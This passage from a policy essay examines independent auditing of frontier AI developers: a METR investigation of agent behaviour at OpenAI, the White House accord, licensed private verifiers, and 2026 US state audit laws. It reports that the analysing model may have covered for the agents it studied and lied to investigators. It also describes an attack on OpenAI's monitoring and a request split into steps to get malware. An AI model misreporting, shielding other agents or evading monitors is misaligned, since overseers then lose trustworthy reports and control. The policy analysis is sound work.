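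The three investigators also could not read all the evidence in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. More time, or a model from another company, might have reduced these problems.

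OpenAI gave METR free model use that would have cost roughly $400,000. Stan pointed out that it was awkward for a company to fund an inquiry into its own agents. But the sum was only about 0.6% of the $71 million METR had just raised, so METR could have paid it. Even then, METR would have depended on OpenAI for the records, the interviews and permission to run the analysis at ten times the original speed.

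OpenAI also had some control over the public text. The two sides agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators marked paraphrases and stated at the top that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is a good safeguard that other evaluators could easily copy.

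A footnote contains the strongest evidence about independence. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the wish to be invited back influenced how they wrote even though they had taken no fee.

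Some commenters on the LessWrong forum harshly criticized *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One called the work valuable but denied that it was independent "in any sense", because future access and free model use depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought the team was far too small. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data, and that the result was much better than a report from the company alone. "In any sense" is too strong for a report that corrected the company's account and listed its own weaknesses at length. OpenAI also continued to work with METR afterwards. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found a number of new vulnerabilities.

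### The White House accord

Until September 2026 each developer decided for itself whether to arrange this kind of check. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

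1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
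4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The accord goes further in one respect than the investigation at OpenAI, because the outsider would examine the company's safeguards, which METR's agreement excluded. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei described it as only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

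The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
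| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards, the obvious basis for an audit, are due. An auditor hired early could help the company write good standards, but it would then be judging its own advice, a conflict that Desai also warns about.

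Desai points out that the accord also does not say who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Stan notes that the accord sets no date for finishing an audit, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines. The external auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers includes a public report.

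If Marlpit joined the accord, it could hire the consultants who had designed its controls as its auditors, limit them to one minor product and give them three years. It would still have met the deadline for hiring an auditor, and nobody could easily prove that it had broken its word. If someone found out, Marlpit would risk embarrassment and possibly the irritation of a White House that has already used export controls against one developer.

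The companies' choice of auditors will be the first sign of how seriously they take the promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which relays Semafor's report of the meeting, does not name any. Large audit firms have the staff and the procedures, but may know little about how models behave. METR knows how models behave but lacks the staff and procedures of a large firm, and because it takes no payment, it cannot easily serve six large companies every year. Desai expects that good assessments will need both kinds of expertise.

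The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a separate international pledge, is even vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the accord, and the Paris Call adds little to its promise of an external auditor.

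### Access that depends on goodwill

Speed is the best argument for voluntary assurance. METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended. A bill that California's legislature passed that month gives the state until January 2028 to certify its first independent verifiers. Models will have changed a great deal by then, so a legislature writing detailed audit rules today could easily require the wrong tests.

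Voluntary work can also go deeper than a formal inspection. OpenAI's researchers answered questions during a crisis and collected more data when the investigators asked. A company facing a fine would probably have sent lawyers to the same meetings. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside Anthropic would take this cooperation further, and Apollo also wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. But Chiodo expects evaluators to become friends with the people they assess if they have a desk at the company and are invited to staff drinks. Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

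A developer can stop cooperating whenever the answers become too damaging. It can do so without throwing anyone out, by setting narrower dates or offering two days instead of six. It can also not call outsiders after the next incident, and they may never learn that there was something to investigate. The companies that volunteer may also be the ones with the least to hide. METR lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as past partners in its trial risk assessments, but not xAI or Nvidia.

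Voluntary assurance therefore works well for finding faults that a developer wants to fix, such as Marlpit's weak safeguards, but is much less reliable for uncovering facts the developer would rather keep quiet, such as the forty contractors. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A standing agreement with the developer would help somewhat by fixing the questions, access and publication rules before anything goes wrong, so that the developer could not tailor the scope to what it already knew. The developer could still cancel the agreement, but only openly, and customers and regulators could draw their own conclusions.

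## Why let governments license competing private verifiers?

Supporters of licensing want the expertise and speed of private assessors while relying less on developers' goodwill. The government would license several independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would compete for developers' business.

### Regulatory markets

The idea goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their longer 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, finds two gaps in existing AI rules.

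One gap is technical, because laws require AI to be "fair" or "robust" without saying what a system must do to pass. By contrast, a doll fails Canada's toy safety rules if its fabric catches fire within a second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves such details to each company. The other gap is democratic. When governments ask industry standards bodies to fill in the details, engineers who mostly work for the companies end up deciding political questions, such as how much bias is acceptable. The public can't easily read the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

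Their proposal, which they call regulatory markets, has five steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the result.
3. Every developer that the law covers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch later.
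4. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them, and can fine those that don't. It may also build new tools, such as software that monitors a client's systems automatically.
5. The government audits the regulators and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on safety, because each would lose its licence if it failed to achieve the result required by the government.

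Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license testers whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model would not give terrorists significant help. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and add specific measurements as the science improved.

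The proposal works only if there are enough developers to support several regulators and developers can switch between them easily. The government may have to cap each regulator's market share and prevent collusion. It also needs technical staff, money for supervision, and the will to take a licence away.

Frontier AI may have too few developers for licensed private regulators to save a government much work. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of, for example, 1,000 companies. But only six companies signed the White House accord, so supervising five regulators instead would save almost no work. Hadfield and Clark hope for a global market, in which each country licenses the regulators it trusts and a developer can use the same regulator in several countries. That would spare developers some duplicated work, but it would not add many frontier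 developers.

### Private governance

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, builds on this work in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) but is more suspicious of government. He worries that every group AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, could lobby a single AI regulator to slow the technology down. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, since it has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips despite support from both parties.

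Another argument, made by Ball in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, is that nobody yet knows how to govern AI, so it is better to let several private bodies experiment than to give one agency the power to impose its guesses. Ball admits that this means trusting the AI field to help govern itself, but considers the risk worth taking.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that write and publish their own safety standards. Developers that choose to join one undergo a yearly audit and in return gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models.

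Ball wants verifiers to oversee AI developers the way bank supervisors oversee banks, watching the whole business rather than approving each loan, because a verdict on any one version of a model soon goes out of date. A verifier would look at Marlpit's internal models and working practices as well as its products, so it would have a good chance of finding the forty contractors. One weakness of the comparison is that bank supervisors are public officials, while Ball's verifiers would be private bodies competing for the developers' business.

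Ball proposes a way to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient verifier. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all of that verifier's clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This penalty, which Ball concedes is blunt, would give a careful developer a reason to avoid lax verifiers. But the developer may not be able to tell which verifiers are lax, because it will not see their confidential work for its rivals. The commission might also hesitate to impose a penalty that exposes several innocent companies to lawsuits at once.

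### Fathom's version

Fathom, an American non-profit, has done the most to turn these ideas into legislation. It says it takes money from philanthropists but not corporations. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary scheme in which the government sets the goals, licensed IVOs work out the technical criteria, and developers that meet the criteria earn a seal of approval. Each state can decide whether the seal also gives developers protection in court. California has since enacted a voluntary IVO scheme, according to Senator McNerney's office.

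By June 2026 Fathom no longer wanted the whole scheme to be voluntary. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for compulsory checks on catastrophic risks, such as large-scale hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It would keep the scheme voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage.

| Question | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers join? | Yes | No | Yes for catastrophic risks, no for ordinary harm |
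| Who sets the goals? | Government | The law limits the scheme to injury and property loss; lawmakers could add targets later | Government |
| Who writes the technical standard? | Each private regulator | Each private body | Each IVO |
| What does a certified developer gain in court? | Nothing specified | Immunity from claims over misuse by others, with exceptions | Up to each state |

Fathom's model separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter less fully than Fathom says, because the IVO both writes the technical criteria and tests against them. All three proposals give verifiers both roles, so the government's goals have to be precise enough to stop a verifier from setting criteria that are too easy to meet. Ball's version has the weakest such check, since it starts without any government targets.

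Some of the people behind these proposals also have ties to each other. Ball wrote the 2025 paper while a fellow at Fathom, and Hadfield writes with Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman. Clark's company would be among those supervised. The agreement among the proposals is therefore weaker evidence than three independent endorsements.

### What a certificate is worth in court

A voluntary scheme needs to reward companies for getting certified. The most controversial reward is liability protection, which gives certified companies a legal advantage when someone sues them. This protection can be as limited as a small change in what each side has to prove, or as broad as complete immunity.

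Suppose Ruth, who owns a pharmacy, uses Marlpit's model to do her accounts. Another customer splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps and gets the model to write malicious software, which destroys Ruth's records and costs her $400,000. The attacker disappears, so Ruth sues Marlpit for negligence. A licensed verifier had certified Marlpit the month before.

If Marlpit has no protection, Ruth has to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Marlpit can show the jury its certificate, but the jury may still decide that any careful developer would have tested for split requests.

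Under a rebuttable presumption of care, the court assumes that Marlpit was careful unless Ruth shows otherwise. An email in which Marlpit's managers dismiss a warning about split requests might be enough. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* mentions an Ohio bill that takes this approach, and Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that a Fathom speaker described IVO certification in similar terms. The presumption may change less than it seems to, because Ruth would have to prove carelessness anyway. Its effect depends largely on how much evidence the law requires from her.

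Under the immunity Ball prefers, Ruth bears the $400,000 loss herself even if Marlpit was careless, because the harm came from another customer's misuse. She can win only if Marlpit was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, for example if it hid the flaw from its verifier. The immunity would not apply if the model had destroyed her records by mistake, without anyone misusing it.

Ball also offers weaker versions of the immunity. It could apply only up to a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, above which developers would get either a presumption of care or no protection. A presumption could also replace immunity, though Ball expects fewer developers would then join.

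The case for immunity rests on a comparison with other basic technologies. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company for it, and Ball thinks AI will become just as fundamental as the phone. Without immunity, juries with no knowledge of AI would set the first real safety standards by deciding unusual cases one at a time. Lawyers would also tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault.

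Ball is right that lawsuits are slow and unpredictable, but the phone company is a poor comparison. A phone company cannot refuse to carry a fraudulent sentence, whereas Marlpit can train its model to refuse a request and watch for customers who try to get around the refusal. Ball lists both kinds of work among the safety tasks that only the developer can take charge of. Ball also complains that only about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But Ball's plan includes no such programme for AI, so Ruth would get nothing.

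The main critic of liability protection is Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that a company facing lawsuits has a reason to reduce risk in any way worth the cost, while a company with a shield has a reason to do only what earns the shield. If Marlpit discovered the split-request problem a week after certification, and its verifier's standard did not mention such requests, immunity would weaken its incentive to fix it. The exception for gross negligence would preserve that incentive only in extreme cases.

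Ball's later comments strengthen Weil's case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball called liability a good way to govern AI while so much is uncertain. But Ball added that it does little to prevent disasters whose damages exceed what the company owns, since the company would go bankrupt whether it owed twice its value or a hundred times. Liability therefore works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for, like Ruth's. Voluntary schemes would offer companies protection from lawsuits over this same kind of harm in exchange for certification, so they could weaken lawsuits where lawsuits are most useful.

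A presumption of care is easier to defend than immunity because it rewards a developer for undergoing a serious check but still lets Ruth win if she can show that the check missed something Marlpit should have fixed. States could also leave the law unchanged and rely on other rewards. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that insurers could charge certified developers less and that large customers could refuse to buy from uncertified ones.

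### Does competition make verifiers better?

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield says she would not simply give CAISI more money to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." She thinks licensing would turn the work of a few small organisations, such as METR, into an industry and attract investment and talent.

Competition could give verifiers a reason to improve their tests. Speakers at a Fathom workshop in February 2026 said that typical evaluations use only a handful of prompts, although some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges with a user. A verifier that found a cheap way to run such long tests could charge less than its rivals and find more problems. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that this kind of competition will lead to a "race to the top".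 The workshop speakers also said that demand for independent checks was still weak and that investors were hesitant. A law requiring every frontier developer to buy a check would create demand immediately, while a voluntary seal might not.

But the developers are the customers, and a developer does not necessarily want the best test. If a verifier finds the split-request problem, Marlpit will have to spend weeks on repairs just before a release. Simply by preferring verifiers with a reputation for finishing on time, Marlpit can end up choosing one that misses such problems. Weil expects competition to favour lax verifiers for this reason, and compares them with the credit-rating agencies that approved bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

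Ball hopes reputation will work against this, because large companies will want AI they can trust. Weil replies that customers insist on safety mainly when they are at risk themselves, as with a toaster that could catch fire in their kitchen. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and they have no say in which verifier its developer uses.

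The threat of losing a licence could also keep verifiers honest, but it seems to work badly when there are few developers. Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay it $2 million a year. If it reports that one of them, Marlpit, has faulty safeguards, it expects to lose that client's $2 million. If it stays quiet and the government notices, it loses its licence and all $10 million. Staying quiet is more profitable unless the government has more than a 20% chance of noticing. With two clients, that threshold rises to 50%. If Marlpit is the only client, the verifier expects to lose all its fees by reporting the fault, so losing its licence would be no worse. This example exaggerates the temptation, since some clients will accept bad news and most verifiers care about more than this year's fees. Still, five verifiers sharing six frontier developers would have only one or two clients each.

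For competition to reward better methods, the government would have to know which verifiers are good. It would need to measure at least three things:

- How often each verifier misses a dangerous flaw. Government testers could retest a random sample of the models it has passed, or give it a model in which they have hidden a flaw.
- How much harm its clients' models cause, after allowing for how many people use them and for what.
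- How often developers leave it after a bad report, and which verifiers they move to.

Officials can compare verifiers by counting harms like fraud or car accidents, which are common enough for the comparison to be useful. For engineered pandemics, the government has to test the verifiers directly, because even the worst verifier would probably have no pandemics to count.

### Can a weak state judge the results?

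Weil's other objection is that a government able to stop verifiers from being lenient would have much less reason to hire them. Supporters of licensing say that governments do not understand AI well enough to regulate it directly. But to keep verifiers strict, a government needs experts who can challenge their technical judgements and officials who can resist pressure from powerful companies.

Hadfield and Clark concede that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will and that the government would still have to recruit technical experts. They themselves cite the rating agencies and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as examples of what happens when governments do not supervise the private checkers they rely on. But they argue that supervision is a smaller job than regulation, because officials would not have to invent the tests, developers' fees would cover part of the cost,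 and rival verifiers would have a reason to report each other for cheating.

The reply is convincing for harms that officials can count. A transport department can compare accident rates without knowing how to build a self-driving car. The reply is much less convincing for biological weapons, where the experts in Hadfield and Clark's example would need to know nearly as much as the testers to judge whether a test justifies "high confidence". A government might recruit a dozen such people even if it could not recruit hundreds, and CAISI already employs some. But they would be supervising an industry that hardly exists. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

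Governments may also be able to write detailed tests themselves. China's official standards body requires developers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked in a test, and may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody knows how this affects the quality or cost of the models. A fixed list of questions would also be unlikely to show whether a user could get around a refusal by splitting up the request.

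Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits its voluntary scheme better than the compulsory one, and considers it an open question whether there should be one IVO or several. Some people in government and industry prefer a single body. Lawfare reports that Google proposed one in June 2026, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. In July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that the treasury secretary had helped to develop. With a single body, developers could not shop around for a lenient verifier. But the body would have no competitors with a reason to expose its mistakes, and the AI industry would fund the version proposed by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

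## What do the American audit laws and bills of 2026 require?

In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to use one. Connecticut will try out a few independent verification organizations (IVOs) for three years, and Virginia ordered a study of them. A draft bill in Congress would go further than any of the state laws.

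### Illinois

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year they must also hire a third party to audit whether they have done so.

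The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The act does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the company writes most of the standard that its auditor will apply, and a modest framework is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should stop a company from presenting a weak framework as a strong one.

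If Marlpit were large enough for the act to apply, the auditor would have a good chance of finding the forty contractors who can copy the weights, because Marlpit's published policy allows only a dozen employees to do so. The auditor would probably miss the faulty safeguards. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who gets malware out of Marlpit's model by splitting up a request is directing the attack personally, so Marlpit could arguably leave that danger out of its framework, and the auditor would then have no promise about it to check.

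Marlpit chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Illinois has no list of approved auditors. The act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but Marlpit judges who has it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in Marlpit, but not one that wants to be hired again next year. They also do not expressly stop a consultancy from auditing a framework that it helped to write. The act does require auditors to disclose any conflicts of interest in the report and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may rule out such an audit.

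The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever Marlpit has published under the act. Marlpit can require the auditor to read them on Marlpit's premises without taking notes or copies. The act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model. If Chiodo is right that auditors learn mainly by talking to people, leaving out interviews is a serious omission.

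In its report, the auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The company, which makes the redactions, can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. An official who suspected that Marlpit was using a claim of trade secrecy to hide the contractors would need some other legal power to see the unredacted report.

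Under the Illinois act, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a company skips the audit or breaks its own framework. A bad audit report has no automatic effect, but the attorney general can use it as evidence. For any company the act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of annual revenue.

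The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, before the first audits begin. This is ordinary legal advice, but a developer that follows it may show its auditors less.

### How California's SB 813 shrank

Early versions of SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. According to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the developer of a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Legislators later dropped the presumption and proposed that a state commission designate independent verification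 organizations (IVOs).

By June 2026 the bill would also have the planned commission write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for best practice beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have enough expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. The chamber also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking process, with public notice and court review.

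Both complaints had some merit, and the committee suggested ways to address them, such as giving the commission more staff or having specialist groups draft each standard. In August the legislature instead removed the commission and the duty to write standards. It gave the remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The legislature also stated explicitly that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California.

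The governor signed the bill on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application rules, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It sets no date for designating the first IVO.

Each applicant proposes its own metrics and methods. California's agency must consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies, but it does not have to set a safety goal for IVOs. In Hadfield and Clark's theory, a goal set by the government is the main thing that stops private verifiers from competing to be lenient.

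To address independence, the law requires the agency to consider, when it writes its criteria, whether an IVO is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to tell them what it found at any company. The law also does not guarantee an IVO access to anything.

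In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If Ruth, the pharmacist who lost $400,000, sued Marlpit in California, Marlpit could show the jury its audit, as it probably could have done without SB 813. The change since the bill's early versions helps Ruth but gives Marlpit much less reason to pay for an audit.

### California's register of auditors

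AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, has more force. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model can hack would probably not count as one.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, a description of its services, its procedures and the standards it uses. It does not have to pass an examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The register will help companies find auditors and help the public report misconduct, but it will not show which auditors are competent.

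The rules on conflicts of interest are the most detailed in any of the year's new laws:

- An auditor may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a security system that it designed for the company.
- Nobody on the audit team may seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
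- Nobody may join the team if they had a significant part in the work under audit, as an employee of the company, within the previous 12 months.

The ban on auditing one's own work would stop Marlpit from using the consultants who designed its controls as its auditors. The White House accord would allow this. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from working for the company until 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them accept a job there as soon as the audit ends.

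Licensed accountants can follow their profession's code instead of these rules. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board for investigation. The exemption avoids duplicating an established system of discipline, but it also means a large accounting firm and a small AI specialist could do the same audit under different independence rules.

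Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor that found the forty contractors would have to tell only Marlpit. The report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor could not examine, which would be a useful warning to outsiders if they could read it. The law protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor is breaking the rules, but not if they report a danger at the client.

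The Assembly committee's analysis explains why AB 1405 regulates AI audits even though nobody has to buy one. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier bills, including SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was uncertainty about who could do them and under what rules. AB 1405 partly removes that obstacle. Two bills on companion chatbots that were still before the legislature in July, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would require annual audits, so legislators may already have had a use in mind for the registered auditors.

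### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's pilot is closer than California's scheme to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs. The pilot runs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, and developers can choose whether to take part.

Each applicant names the risks it will check for, proposes an acceptable level for each, and explains how it will measure whether the models it verifies stay within those levels. The department then signs an agreement with each approved IVO that sets the scope and the minimum standards, so the state has a say in the goal the verifier proposes.

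Connecticut also addresses two problems that the other state laws do not. An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as to its training data or intended use, and for suspending the verification if necessary. The department can drop an IVO if a model it verified causes the type of harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a material flaw in the IVO's methods. This gives a verifier some reason to be strict, at least about harms common enough to show up within three years.

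The act contains few rules on the independence of IVOs. They submit their own policies on conflicts of interest, and the section on the pilot does not specify who pays them or restrict their fees.

If a private person sues a verified company for injury or property damage, the company can use its verification as evidence, provided the IVO's approved scope covers the harm. It cannot use the verification against the state. It also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. If Marlpit had ignored an instruction from its IVO to fix the split-request problem, it could not rely on this rule in Ruth's lawsuit. Connecticut is the only one of these states to give developers a legal reason to do what the verifier tells them.

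The department has to run the pilot within its existing budget and evaluate it by 31 December 2028, only eighteen months after it starts. The evaluation will cover, among other things, how many companies took part, which could be very few.

Virginia considered a permanent licensing scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs). As introduced, HB 797 would have let them apply for licences from the state's information technology agency, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study instead. *Chapter 426* directs the Assembly's technology commission to consider whether anyone can reliably measure the risks of AI models, what a scheme would cost, and whether a state agency could run it. The report was due on 1 November 2026. The act creates no duties for developers or assessors.

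### Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

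The draft improves on the Illinois act in three ways, judging by the California committee's summary of it. First, IVOs would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. An IVO could tell Marlpit that its framework ought to cover malware, while an Illinois auditor could only report that Marlpit had followed its existing framework. Second, developers would have to give IVOs timely access to staff as well as to unredacted records. Third, the results would go to CAISI, which could refer a case to the attorney general. Marlpit could still ignore its IVO's recommendations.

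Amodei asked for more than this in an essay published the same month. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for their ability to hack, help build biological weapons, escape control or speed up AI research. Under his proposal, a model that did badly could not be released, or would have to be withdrawn. None of the state laws requires such tests or blocks a release because of an assessor's findings.

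The FRONTIER Act followed the draft, but neither has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so they will decide what the next Congress takes up. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and his executive order in June expressly avoided compulsory licensing.

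### The answers side by side

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | No | No | No | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers |
| Who can be the assessor? | Any competent third party | An IVO designated by the state | Any registered auditor | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | An IVO licensed by CAISI |
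| Who selects and pays? | Developer | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Company, if it wants an audit | Developer selects; payment not specified | Developer selects |
| Which conflicts are barred? | Financial interests; fees tied to the result | Agency must consider control by the company and fees tied to the result | Ties that impair independence; auditing one's own work; some job moves | Each IVO proposes its own policy | CAISI would decide |
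| What access is guaranteed? | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | None | None, but the report must describe gaps | None specified | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| Who receives the findings? | Developer; redacted copy to the state and the public | Not specified | The audited company | State receives data and an annual report from each IVO | CAISI; public sees combined results |
| What does the result change? | Evidence for a penalty | Evidence in lawsuits | Nothing specified | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Possible referral to the attorney general |
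| When do the duties begin? | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 July 2027 | Not in force |

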